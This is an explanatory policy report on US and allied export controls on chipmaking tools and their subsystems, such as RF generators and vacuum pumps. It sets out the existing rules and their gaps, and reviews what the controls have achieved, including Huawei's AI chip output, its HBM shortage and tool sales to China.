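# Export controls on the subsystems of chipmaking tools, and how to choose those that would most delay Chinese toolmakers

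## Chipmaking tools, their subsystems and why controls on them are proposed

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to slow China's production of advanced chips, mainly by restricting AI chips, finished chipmaking machines, and sales to named Chinese companies. A newer proposal would also restrict the modules inside those machines, such as light sources, vacuum pumps and power supplies. Chinese companies that build chipmaking machines still buy many of these modules abroad, and supporters of the proposal expect that without them the Chinese machines would arrive later or work worse. The effect depends heavily on which modules the government picks, since some have many suppliers around the world and a few have only one.

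### How a chip is made

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disk of silicon. The steps are roughly the same for each patterned layer. A deposition tool coats the wafer with a film, in some cases one layer of atoms at a time. Another machine spreads a light-sensitive coating called photoresist over the film. A lithography tool then projects the circuit pattern onto the photoresist with ultraviolet light. Once developed, the photoresist covers only parts of the film. An etching tool cuts away the uncovered film, and a cleaning tool strips off the remaining photoresist. Inspection and measurement tools check for defects before the steps are repeated. At some points in the process, ion implanters also fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity, and chemical mechanical planarization (CMP) tools polish the surface flat.

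Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of such steps on dozens of different machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a primer from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The machines account for 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab. Prices start at $5–10 million per machine and reach nearly $400 million for an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tool, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) tools still print most layers of every modern chip.

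The industry sorts chips by node, a generation of manufacturing technology named after a length, such as 28 nm or 7 nm (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). Smaller nodes are more advanced. A wafer has to pass through every kind of step, so a fab without lithography tools can't produce chips, however good its other tools are. A government that wants to hold a fab back therefore only has to deny it the tools for one step, provided the fab can't replace them. Similarly, a government can hold back a toolmaker by denying it one subsystem that its machines need and that it can't replace.

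### Inside an etching tool

In a plasma etching tool, for example, the wafer enters a sealed chamber, where a vacuum pump keeps the pressure very low. A gas delivery unit lets in small, exact flows of reactive gas, often containing fluorine or chlorine. A radio-frequency (RF) generator supplies the power that turns the gas into a plasma, a mixture of ions, electrons and reactive fragments. The wafer holder grips the wafer with an electric field and keeps its temperature steady. A second RF supply, connected to the holder, pulls ions straight down so that they cut trenches with vertical walls. Control electronics read the sensors, adjust the gas, pressure and power, and stop the process when the target layer has been removed.

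A chipmaking tool, also known as semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME), is the whole machine that a fab buys. Its subsystems are self-contained modules that each do one job, such as the pump, the gas unit, the RF generator and the wafer holder. Toolmakers can often buy these from specialists. A component is a smaller part of a subsystem, such as a bearing in the pump, a valve seal in the gas line or a pressure sensor.

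Official documents use these terms more loosely. Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, uses "subcomponents" for much the same modules in his congressional testimony (McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*), and congressional investigators use "components" for everything below the level of the tool. The boundaries also depend on a company's place in the supply chain. An RF generator is a subsystem to the company that assembles etching tools but a finished product to the company that makes it, which buys power transistors from another supplier. A Chinese firm that learns to build the generator may therefore still depend on a foreign supplier for parts such as the transistors.

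### Who makes the tools

Five companies hold an estimated 80–85% of the world market for chipmaking tools, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025). Three are American: Applied Materials, which makes most kinds of tool except lithography; Lam Research, which specialises in etching, deposition and cleaning; and KLA, which makes inspection and process-control tools. Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with Lam and Applied Materials across much of their range. ASML has about 83% of the lithography market, ahead of Canon and Nikon of Japan.

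Worldwide sales of chipmaking tools in 2025 were $136.2 billion according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, and $135.1 billion according to the industry association SEMI (2026). ASML had the highest sales, at $27.5 billion.

The main Chinese toolmakers are Naura, which makes both etching and deposition tools; AMEC, known for etching; Piotech, for deposition; and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), for lithography. Estimates of their size differ. The Japanese research firm Global Net ranked Naura fifth in the world by 2025 sales, AMEC 13th and SMEE 20th (fnnews, 2026, citing the *Nikkei*). In 2022 Naura was the only Chinese company in the top 20, in eighth place. TechInsights's top five includes KLA and no Chinese company. Naura had not yet published its 2025 revenue when the Global Net list came out, and Global Net worked partly from estimates (China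 Daily, 2026). Naura also sells equipment to battery and solar-cell makers. Industry sources interviewed for *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a 2024 study by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), put that business at about 18% of Naura's revenue. For chipmaking tools alone, TechInsights is probably the safer guide.

Shares by type of tool are more informative than company rankings. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University tracks them with TechInsights data. The 2025 figures below come from *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026). The other columns come from CSET's *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive* (2025), which covers the years up to 2024.

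| Tool type | China's share of world sales, 2025 | Largest supplier country, 2024 | Main Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMP | 12.6% | United States, 60% | Hwatsing |
| Etching and cleaning | 10.2% | United States, 59% of dry (plasma) etching | Naura, AMEC |
| Deposition | 9.8% | United States, 61% | Naura, Piotech, AMEC |
| Lithography | 0.2% | Netherlands, 79% | SMEE |

China's largest gain in market share in 2025 was in ion implanters, up 2.8 percentage points, followed by deposition tools, up 2.4. These figures are based on revenue that companies report themselves, lag behind technical progress, and exclude tools that a conglomerate builds only for its own fabs, which may matter for Huawei. They also combine old and new technology. For instance, China had under 1% of the market for atomic layer deposition, the most advanced kind of deposition, in 2024.

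Chinese toolmakers have a much larger share of the market inside China, though its size depends on whether one counts spending or machines. Lee (2026), in the Korean newspaper *ETNews*, cites a Chinese research firm's figures that Chinese tools made up about 23% of Chinese chipmakers' spending on new equipment but 35% of the machines installed in their fabs. The gap suggests that Chinese tools are cheaper on average, or do less demanding jobs. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* also gives a share of 35% for 2025, up from 25% a year before, but the *ETNews* breakdown suggests that this may not be a share of spending. The market research firm Yole Group puts the domestic share at over 30% in deposition, in etching and cleaning, and in CMP, but at about 12% in ion implantation and inspection.

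McGuire judged in late 2025 that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make chips no more advanced than 90 nm, a generation the industry first sold in 2004. The weakest Chinese tool sets that limit, however well the others sell, so the averages above don't measure independence from foreign tools.

### Why a subsystem is a different target

A Chinese fab that cannot buy a foreign etching tool can either do without or buy one from a Chinese toolmaker. Controls on finished tools therefore hurt the fab, but from Washington's point of view they have a drawback: they also send orders to Chinese toolmakers, who gain the production experience and engineering feedback they need to improve their machines. Subsystem controls restrict the toolmaker. If it cannot get a good enough RF generator, it cannot deliver the machine that would have replaced the foreign one, and the fab has to do without.

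The leverage from controlling subsystems depends on how much toolmakers buy from outside vendors. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that they "often source half or more" of their parts this way. One of its examples is ASML, which buys all its critical optics from the German company Carl Zeiss SMT. ASML told investors in its 2024 annual report that if Zeiss stopped supplying it, "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". If the world's largest toolmaker cannot replace a supplier, a smaller Chinese rival is unlikely to find it easier. But Zeiss is an extreme case. Toolmakers often design their machines to accept competing subsystems from several vendors, as McGuire notes, and the two largest supplier countries are the United States and Japan. If the United States alone restricted a pump that a Japanese company also sells, Chinese toolmakers would mostly buy it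 from Japan instead.

There are signs that the supply of parts is already holding Chinese toolmakers back. Li (2026) reported in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*, an article for the Taiwanese trade paper *DIGITIMES*, that the toolmakers had record orders stretching into 2027 but that slow delivery of components could delay the revenue. This is weak evidence for controls, because chipmakers everywhere were buying equipment in 2026 and a worldwide queue for parts would cause the same delays.

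The main objection is that if controls on finished tools give Chinese toolmakers a protected market, controls on subsystems do the same for Chinese pump and generator makers. Allen answers that China wanted to replace foreign equipment long before the controls. One target in a 2015 government roadmap was for 30% of the process equipment for 20–14 nm chips to be Chinese by 2025. On this view, controls make replacing foreign equipment much harder without making China much more determined to do it. Allen also points out that until October 2022, American companies could in general legally sell critical subsystems and expert advice to firms trying to displace American toolmakers. The Select Committee adds that subsystem controls would force Chinese toolmakers to develop many more parts at the same time.

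Allen is persuasive about the government's motives but less so about customers' motives. State support for Chinese tools began in earnest in 2014, but domestic sales stayed low through 2021 because few fabs wanted the machines, according to CSIS's own account of the localisation drive. Sales grew quickly once controls made the supply of foreign tools uncertain. Toolmakers would presumably behave the same way, since a company that can import a proven pump has little reason to risk its reputation on a local one, whatever Beijing plans. A subsystem control would therefore probably create willing customers for Chinese suppliers, and it would delay toolmakers only where those suppliers need years to make a good enough product.

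Many subsystems have more than one use, which complicates controls on them. The same type of pump may go into a new Chinese etching tool, serve as a spare part for an American tool already installed in a Chinese fab, or be used in a solar-cell factory. Controlling it would therefore affect fabs as well as toolmakers, along with some buyers unconnected to advanced chips.

### What the US government has proposed

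The proposal became official policy on 23 July 2025, when the White House released *America's AI Action Plan*. Under the heading "Plug Loopholes in Existing Semiconductor Manufacturing Export Controls", the plan instructs the Commerce Department to "develop new export controls on semiconductor manufacturing sub-systems". The stated reason is that the United States and its allies control the major systems but "do not control many of the component sub-systems". Existing rules already cover some parts and some buyers.

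The passage doesn't name any subsystems, set a deadline or give criteria for choosing which subsystems to control. The next passage says allies should follow US controls "and not backfill", meaning that their companies should not take over the sales that American companies give up. If allies do backfill, the plan proposes using secondary tariffs and the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology.

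In Congress, the Select Committee also recommended in October 2025 that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes export controls, restrict the components that matter most for making tools. It wanted BIS to ask the industry, in confidence if necessary, which components those are, and to revise the list every year. This leaves the hard task of choosing them to BIS and to companies with a commercial stake in the choice.

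### Three tests, and what counts as delay

Three tests can narrow the choice.

- **Foreign availability:** can Chinese toolmakers get a comparable subsystem, in sufficient quantity, from suppliers outside the control?
- **Difficulty of domestic production:** how long would Chinese firms need to make a version that toolmakers and fabs accept for production?
- **Delaying effect:** how much later would Chinese toolmakers reach a stated capability than they would have without the control?

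A subsystem can pass the first two tests and fail the third. Suppose a Chinese company is building a lithography tool with an imported light source and optics of its own, and that the optics will take eight more years. A control now cuts off the light source, and a domestic replacement takes five years. If the company can work on both at once, the tool still arrives in year eight and the control has delayed nothing, even though nobody else sells the light source and five years is a long time. Had the optics needed only two years, the same control would have cost the company three. (The numbers are invented. In practice the two projects would compete for engineers, so the first case might show some delay too.)

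Delay in this sense is the time between when the toolmaker would have reached the stated capability without the control and when it reaches it with the control. The first date can't be observed. Lost sales, higher costs and protests from the Chinese government count only if they change the length of the delay. Stockpiles reduce it, because a toolmaker with two years' supply of pumps has two years to find or build another before its production suffers. The stated capability also has to include a quantity and a standard of quality. A toolmaker may build a prototype years before it produces the fiftieth machine that a fab trusts on its production line, and a control can delay that fiftieth machine even if it doesn't delay the prototype.

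## What US and allied rules already cover: AI chips, finished tools and parts

A new control on a subsystem can delay Chinese toolmakers only if they can still buy that subsystem legally, and in some cases they already can't. An American company needs a licence to ship almost anything, even screws, to a Chinese toolmaker on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations subject to this requirement. But US rules don't restrict most Japanese and European suppliers of comparable parts, and they restrict sales to unlisted Chinese toolmakers only in some cases. The gap in existing controls is therefore mostly in what companies outside the United States can sell.

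### The rules since October 2022

Before 2022, the US government mostly acted against individual companies. It added the memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua to the Entity List in 2018 and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, in 2020. Between those listings, according to McGuire, it persuaded the Dutch government to keep all EUV tools out of China.

In October 2022 BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which applied to China as a whole. It restricted AI chips based on their performance, computers containing those chips, and a short list of chipmaking tools based on their capabilities. It also required suppliers to get a licence for otherwise uncontrolled items if they knew the items would go into a Chinese supercomputer or a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips. For AI chips and supercomputer parts, BIS extended the rules to some goods that foreign companies make with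 American technology.

These rules define "advanced" logic chips, which do the computing, as those at 16/14 nm or below. Since December 2024, DRAM, a computer's working memory, has counted as advanced if its memory cell is smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or it holds more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. BIS dropped an older DRAM measure, based on a single length, because fabs could pack in more memory without shrinking that length.

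A year later BIS issued separate rules for tools and for chips. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added more tools to the list and required licences to send them to Macau or to any country under a US arms embargo, including China (this whole group is called "China" below). *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the measures of chip performance to total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area. BIS also began to require licences for AI chips sent to many other countries, to make it harder to resell them to China.

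In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule that matters most for subsystems, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It created new categories of controlled tools and extended US law to more chipmaking equipment made abroad. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need, if its bandwidth density exceeded 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, as every stack then in production did. At the same time, BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*.

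This appears to be the latest general US rule on tools, as BIS's main rules since then have been about chips. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave companies that make or package chips for others new procedures for checking their customers. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed BIS's licensing policy on some AI chips for China, from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case decisions. One condition limits a product's shipments to China and Macau to half the volume that its US customers receive.

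The newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and concerns computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. An exporter needs a licence to send AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will supply a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, at one site or several linked ones. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a TPP of about 15,800. The rule also requires licences for AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there, and makes it harder for some chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad. None of its main provisions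 concerns chipmaking tools or their parts.

### How US rules reach parts

US export controls apply only to items "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations. These include anything in the United States, anything made there (wherever it is now) and some goods made abroad. Whether such an item needs a licence depends on its classification, its buyer and its use.

**Classification.** BIS gives each type of sensitive item a code on the Commerce Control List. Codes that begin with 3B cover chipmaking equipment. Much of the strictest code, 3B001, covers tools that are useful only for advanced chips. These tools are under a country-wide control, so exporters need a licence for any buyer in China. In December 2024 BIS moved seven kinds of tool, including some less advanced DUV lithography machines, from 3B001 to a new code, 3B993, and added several other kinds to the new code. Another new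 code, 3B994, covers certain ion implanters and measurement tools. Fabs also use the tools under both new codes to make older chips, so BIS decided not to put these tools under a country-wide control.

The entries define tools by capability. For example, one paragraph of 3B993 covers etching tools that can cut holes that have openings under 40 nm and are more than 30 times as deep as they are wide. Other paragraphs define a tool partly by its subsystems. An etching tool can fall under 3B001 if, among other features, it can switch gases within 300 milliseconds and its wafer holder has 20 separately controlled heating elements. For 3B993, the figures are 500 milliseconds and 10 elements. But these entries control the complete machine, and a gas unit or wafer holder sold separately comes under the same code only if it counts as a part of such a machine.

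Many tool entries also cover parts that are "specially designed" for the tools. Section 772.1 of the regulations defines these as any parts for use in a listed item, with several exceptions. Ordinary fasteners are exempt, as are parts equivalent to ones already in production for an unlisted or lightly controlled product. A part is also exempt if documents from the time of development show that its maker developed it for general use, or for both listed and unlisted products. A mirror polished for one model of advanced lithography tool would normally stay controlled, while a vacuum pump developed for etching tools, solar-cell lines and laboratories normally would not. Two similar pumps can therefore have different legal status because of how their makers developed them.

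**The end-use control on making tools.** Some parts that are not specially designed still need a licence because of what the buyer will do with them. The rule is paragraph (a)(4) of section 744.23, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. An exporter needs a licence for any item on the Commerce Control List if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone in China will use the item to develop or produce chipmaking tools or their parts. The item need not have anything to do with chipmaking, and the tools include many older types. But the rule doesn't cover goods without their own entry on the list, which the regulations class as EAR99. These include many ordinary industrial parts.

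The same paragraph applies to parts that are shipped through third countries. Suppose an American company sells listed power transistors to a Japanese factory, knowing the factory will build them into RF generators for a Chinese toolmaker. The American company needs a licence to ship the transistors to Japan, even if the finished generator is outside US law.

BIS normally presumes that it will refuse a licence under this section for a Chinese buyer, but it decides case by case if an uncontrolled foreign product does the same job. US licensing therefore already takes some account of foreign availability, but only one application at a time. A temporary general licence, due to expire on 31 December 2026, covers less sensitive items sent to factories in China that make parts for American or allied companies.

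**The Entity List.** Exporters need a licence to supply most companies on the Entity List with anything subject to the regulations, including EAR99 goods. McGuire told Congress that the "vast majority" of Chinese toolmakers are on it. A September 2025 rule extended these restrictions to listed companies' affiliates, but BIS suspended it that November. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, a subsidiary without its own entry generally counts as unlisted, though a supplier that knows the goods will end up with the listed parent still needs a licence.

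**US persons.** Section 744.6 restricts what Americans and American companies may do, even when US law doesn't cover the goods involved. They need a licence to support advanced chip production in China, or to help send China tools that are under the country-wide control. McGuire reports that American companies stopped all maintenance at advanced Chinese fabs as a result. The section probably has little effect on sales of general-purpose parts to toolmakers, because toolmakers don't make chips themselves.

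**Minimum US content.** A foreign-made product can also be subject to the regulations because it contains American parts. For China the usual threshold is 25% of the product's value, counting only parts that would themselves need a licence to go there. Many foreign subsystems probably fall below that. In December 2024 BIS reduced the threshold to zero for two groups of products that contain an American chip: tools under the country-wide control, and other items with 3B codes going to certain companies on the Entity List.

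**The foreign direct product rules.** A product can fall under US law without containing any American parts. Under the two rules that BIS added in December 2024, one chip from a fab that uses American tools is enough, and BIS tells exporters to presume that any chip was made this way. Almost every modern pump controller or RF generator contains a chip, so in practice classification limits these rules. They apply only to items with 3B codes, which exclude most general-purpose subsystems.

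One of the two rules covers tools under the country-wide control, for any buyer in China. The other covers a wider range of 3B items, but only in deals that involve companies marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes these as companies involved in making advanced chips, and describes listed toolmakers separately. A toolmaker can therefore be on the Entity List without the footnote. If so, the Footnote 5 rule still covers a part for a tool that a Footnote 5 fab has ordered, but not a part for a tool that the toolmaker will sell to someone else.

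Both rules also have a large exemption. Companies without a Chinese parent can generally export from 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, without a US licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists these countries in *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*, which does not include South Korea, Taiwan or Malaysia. BIS justifies the exemption on the grounds that the 33 governments belong to international export control groups and have the authority to control the important items themselves. However, they do not necessarily use that authority, particularly for parts.

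### What the Netherlands and Japan control

According to McGuire's November 2025 testimony, Dutch and Japanese country-wide controls on tools largely match the American ones, but all three leave out some DUV lithography machines that only Dutch and Japanese companies make. He says the allies also restrict certain additional tools for advanced Chinese fabs, but still let those fabs buy less advanced tools, which American companies can't sell them, and largely allow their own companies to service machines there.

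McGuire says that allied governments have not restricted exports of parts to Chinese toolmakers, and that they control only components specially designed for tools that are controlled country-wide. If so, a Japanese company needs a licence to send China a module designed for a controlled etching tool, but not to sell a standard pump to Naura.

US government statements are consistent with this. BIS wrote in December 2024 that Chinese buyers of concern were still purchasing chipmaking equipment made outside the United States, and the AI Action Plan says the United States and its allies leave many subsystems uncontrolled. But these sources aren't independent of one another, since McGuire worked on export controls in government. None of them goes through the Dutch and Japanese lists part by part.

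McGuire's statement is slightly too broad if taken literally. Japan and the Netherlands also follow the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. That list includes some precise pressure gauges because uranium enrichment plants use them, and chipmaking tools use similar ones. Both governments can also require a licence for an unlisted item if they suspect a military use. Neither rule would normally stop a toolmaker from buying ordinary power supplies. McGuire's summary is probably right for most subsystems, but the status of a particular part depends on the national lists, which may have changed since he testified.

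### One power supply, six shipments

The table shows whether a seller needs a licence to supply a Chinese toolmaker with an RF generator that the seller knows is wanted for a new etching machine. The generator's maker developed it for general use and also sells it to solar-cell factories and laboratories. It is not specially designed for any listed tool.

| Where the generator is made and shipped from | Toolmaker on the Entity List | Toolmaker not on the Entity List |
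|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, under the Entity List rules (section 744.11) | Yes, under section 744.23(a)(4), if the generator has its own entry on the Commerce Control List; otherwise probably not |
| A US company's plant in Malaysia | Probably not | Probably not |
| A Japanese company's plant in Japan | No US licence in most cases; apparently no Japanese licence | No US licence in most cases; apparently no Japanese licence |

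The rules are clearest for a shipment from the United States to a listed toolmaker. If the toolmaker is unlisted, whether the seller needs a licence depends on the generator's classification, so the seller would have to check its specifications against the Commerce Control List. Even for an EAR99 generator, BIS can individually notify the seller that it needs a licence if BIS sees an unacceptable risk that the generator will end up in a controlled use.

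An American company can sell a generator from Malaysia that it can't sell from the United States, because American ownership of a factory doesn't by itself make the factory's products subject to US law. The Malaysian generator would be subject to US law if more than 25% of its value came from American parts that need a licence for China. The foreign direct product rules don't apply, because the generator has no 3B code.

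The result could change if the company had specially designed the generator for a listed tool, because the generator would then probably have a 3B code. If the tool was under the country-wide control, the company would need a US licence to send the generator to any Chinese toolmaker. A Japanese company with a plant next door would need one too, because the exemption for these items depends on where the exporter is located, and Malaysia is not among the 33 countries. For other 3B codes, the American company would need a licence only if the toolmaker was marked Footnote 5 or was building the machine for a fab with that mark. Even then, the Japanese company would need one only if the generator came under 3B993.

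The American parent may also need a licence for components it sends to Malaysia. If it ships listed transistors from the United States, knowing that they will go into generators for a Chinese toolmaker, the end-use control applies to that shipment. The company can avoid this by buying the transistors outside the United States. The current rules therefore give American suppliers some reason to make general-purpose subsystems abroad with foreign components, at least for Chinese customers.

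The Japanese company is the least restricted. Its generator could be subject to US law because of its American content, as in Malaysia, and an American supplier would need a licence to send the company listed transistors for this purpose. Otherwise the company needs no US licence, and if McGuire is right, it needs no Japanese one either. The Japanese requirement is uncertain mainly because of Japan's controls on unlisted goods with a possible military use. American-made generators remain subject to US law wherever they are, even when a Japanese distributor sells them from its warehouse.

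### What remains uncovered

The table below lists the main remaining gaps, assuming that McGuire's account of the allied rules is still accurate.

| What Chinese toolmakers or fabs can still obtain | Why current rules don't prevent it |
|---|---|
| General-purpose subsystems from Japanese and European companies | The subsystems have no 3B code, and allied governments control only parts specially designed for certain tools |
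| Parts that Japanese and European companies design for less advanced tools | The 33-country exemption removes the US licence requirement, and allied controls cover only parts for the more advanced tools |
| General-purpose subsystems made in Malaysia, South Korea or Taiwan, including by American companies | The foreign direct product rules need a 3B code, and the American content is often too low |
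| Foreign-made parts with 3B codes but outside the country-wide control, for a listed toolmaker without Footnote 5 | The rule for listed companies applies only if a Footnote 5 company is involved, for example as the fab that ordered the tool |
| American-made EAR99 parts, for an unlisted toolmaker | Section 744.23(a)(4) covers only items on the Commerce Control List |
| American-made EAR99 parts, for an unlisted subsidiary of a listed toolmaker | BIS has suspended the rule on affiliates until 10 January 2027 |
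| Servicing by Dutch and Japanese companies at advanced fabs | US limits on servicing apply to Americans, and allied governments largely have no equivalent |

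## What the controls on AI chips and finished tools have achieved so far

After four years of US controls, China remains far behind in advanced chips. Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and Chinese fabs still make their best chips at roughly the 7 nm node. But those fabs bought much more foreign equipment after October 2022 than before, including many lithography machines that can print 7 nm chips, and Chinese toolmakers grew quickly. Analysts agree on most of these facts but disagree about which of them the controls caused.

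### How chips got past the limits

Nvidia responded to the October 2022 limit on AI chips by designing slightly slower ones for China. BIS concluded that these gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSIS (2025), but took a year to tighten the rule. Nvidia's Chinese customers lost more performance under the second limit. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, describes Nvidia's later chip for China, the H20, as a degraded version of its H200 with less than a sixth of the processing power. A seller can design a product just under any numerical limit, so a limit works only if the seller has to give up a lot of performance to meet it.

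Chips also reach China through other countries. The US government justified its November 2026 licence requirements for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries by citing a high risk of illegal diversion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). This risk assessment doesn't show how many chips got through.

Huawei also got around the controls by having chips made abroad. According to McGuire, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies (single pieces of silicon) for Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2023 and 2024. Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, so this was enough for up to 1.5 million chips.

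Washington can also reverse its own chip controls. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. McGuire calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could otherwise produce until 2028 or 2029. Nvidia's lost sales in China are a poor measure of what the US controls achieved, because Beijing has itself refused some imports, including the H20. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market as Nvidia slips* (Deng, 2026) attributes Nvidia's retreat to both geopolitics and China's push for self-reliance.

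### Chinese output and the memory that limits it

The research institute Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Epoch compares their computing power by converting each chip's rated performance into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. Huawei's output would be 880,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.8% of Nvidia's 23 million. Using the high end of Epoch's confidence interval for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia raises this to only 6%. The gap in practice is probably wider, because Huawei's less mature software achieves less of the hardware's rated performance.

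Epoch calculated the 1.5 million figure by adding up the memory Huawei can get. The US has restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China since December 2024, and Chinese companies make only small amounts of it.

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory instead of HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled by the end of 2024, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
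| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese companies CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The HBM control is the closest precedent for a subsystem control, because it denies a manufacturer one part that it can't yet make in quantity. Only about one in six of Huawei's 2026 chips will use Chinese HBM. For the rest, Huawei relied on stockpiles and smuggling, or designed the chip to work without HBM. The 950PR, which was designed this way, moves only 1.6 terabytes of data a second to and from memory, compared with 4 for the 950DT, so Huawei sells it for the stage of running an AI model that depends least on memory speed.

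The precedent also suggests how long a stockpile can delay a control's full effect. Epoch assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile during 2026, up to two years after the control began. If Huawei then has only Chinese HBM, its computing output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output for 2025 differ by a factor of four, partly because they count different things. The US government's figure was at most 200,000 Ascend chips, which the House Select Committee on the CCP describes as indigenously made. Epoch's figure of 800,000 includes chips with TSMC dies and Korean memory. McGuire had treated 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate he knew of, but he still put Huawei at only about 5% of Nvidia's computing output in 2025. The uncertainty about chip numbers therefore makes little difference to the comparison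 with Nvidia. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will remain around four years behind until 2030.

Huawei would probably have trailed Nvidia even without the controls, so its small share doesn't show how much they delayed it. The memory shortage is better evidence, because Huawei has a chip designed for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but too little legally obtained HBM to make that chip in large numbers.

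### Sales of tools to China rose

Sales of finished tools to China rose after the controls began. The five leading toolmakers sold $38 billion of products and services in China in their 2024 fiscal years, 39% of their worldwide revenue, according to figures the Select Committee collected from them. That was 66% more than in fiscal 2022, which implies sales of about $23 billion, or a quarter of revenue, in that year. Most tools were still legal to sell to most Chinese buyers, and the committee alleged no violations.

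Sales to restricted companies are more informative. The committee counted a company as restricted if it was on the Entity List or on either of two other US government lists, which cover investment bans and links to the Chinese military. In 2024, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together sold $786 million of equipment to companies already restricted at the time, 56% less than in 2022. Tokyo Electron sold such companies $1.23 billion of equipment and ASML sold them $2.98 billion, together more than three times as much as in 2022.

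The committee fairly concludes that the foreign sales frustrated the purpose of the US restrictions, but only some of these sales were backfill, meaning that they replaced American sales. ASML has no American competitor in lithography, so most of its $2.98 billion can't have been backfill. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam and Applied Materials, so its $1.23 billion is a better guide to the amount of backfill, although it would have won some of those orders anyway. The growth of the lists of restricted companies also exaggerates the increase in ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales. After the United States listed the memory-chip maker YMTC in December 2022, for example, any later sale to YMTC counted as a sale to a restricted company. But the American toolmakers' sales fell by more than half, even though the same lists applied to them.

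In early 2025 ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies appeared to dip. The committee had data only through March or April, too little to tell whether the dip would last.

American sales also shifted from listed to unlisted Chinese buyers. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies that were already restricted fell by about $900 million, while its sales to all the companies restricted by February 2025 rose by about $2 billion. The committee suspects that newer companies, which Washington had not yet listed, were buying in place of the older ones.

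BIS also licensed many sales to listed companies. One toolmaker applied 196 times between 2021 and 2024 to supply SMIC or a restricted affiliate. BIS approved 110 of the applications, refused 22, and had either returned or not yet decided the other 64. The approved items were probably tools for older chips. These sales took place under a permissive policy, so they are weak evidence of what a strict control would do.

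### Stockpiling of DUV machines

Chinese fabs also bought heavily when they expected rules to tighten. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted exports to China of ASML's three best immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the wafer. Chinese orders for two of those models fell to zero in 2024, but orders for the older NXT:1980i, which most Chinese fabs could still buy, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The NXT:1980i can also make 7 nm chips, though less efficiently.

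| ASML machines | China's share of units sold, 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry lithography | 36% | 52% | 64% |

By revenue, China accounted for only 36% of ASML's sales in 2024, because ASML's much more expensive EUV machines all went elsewhere.

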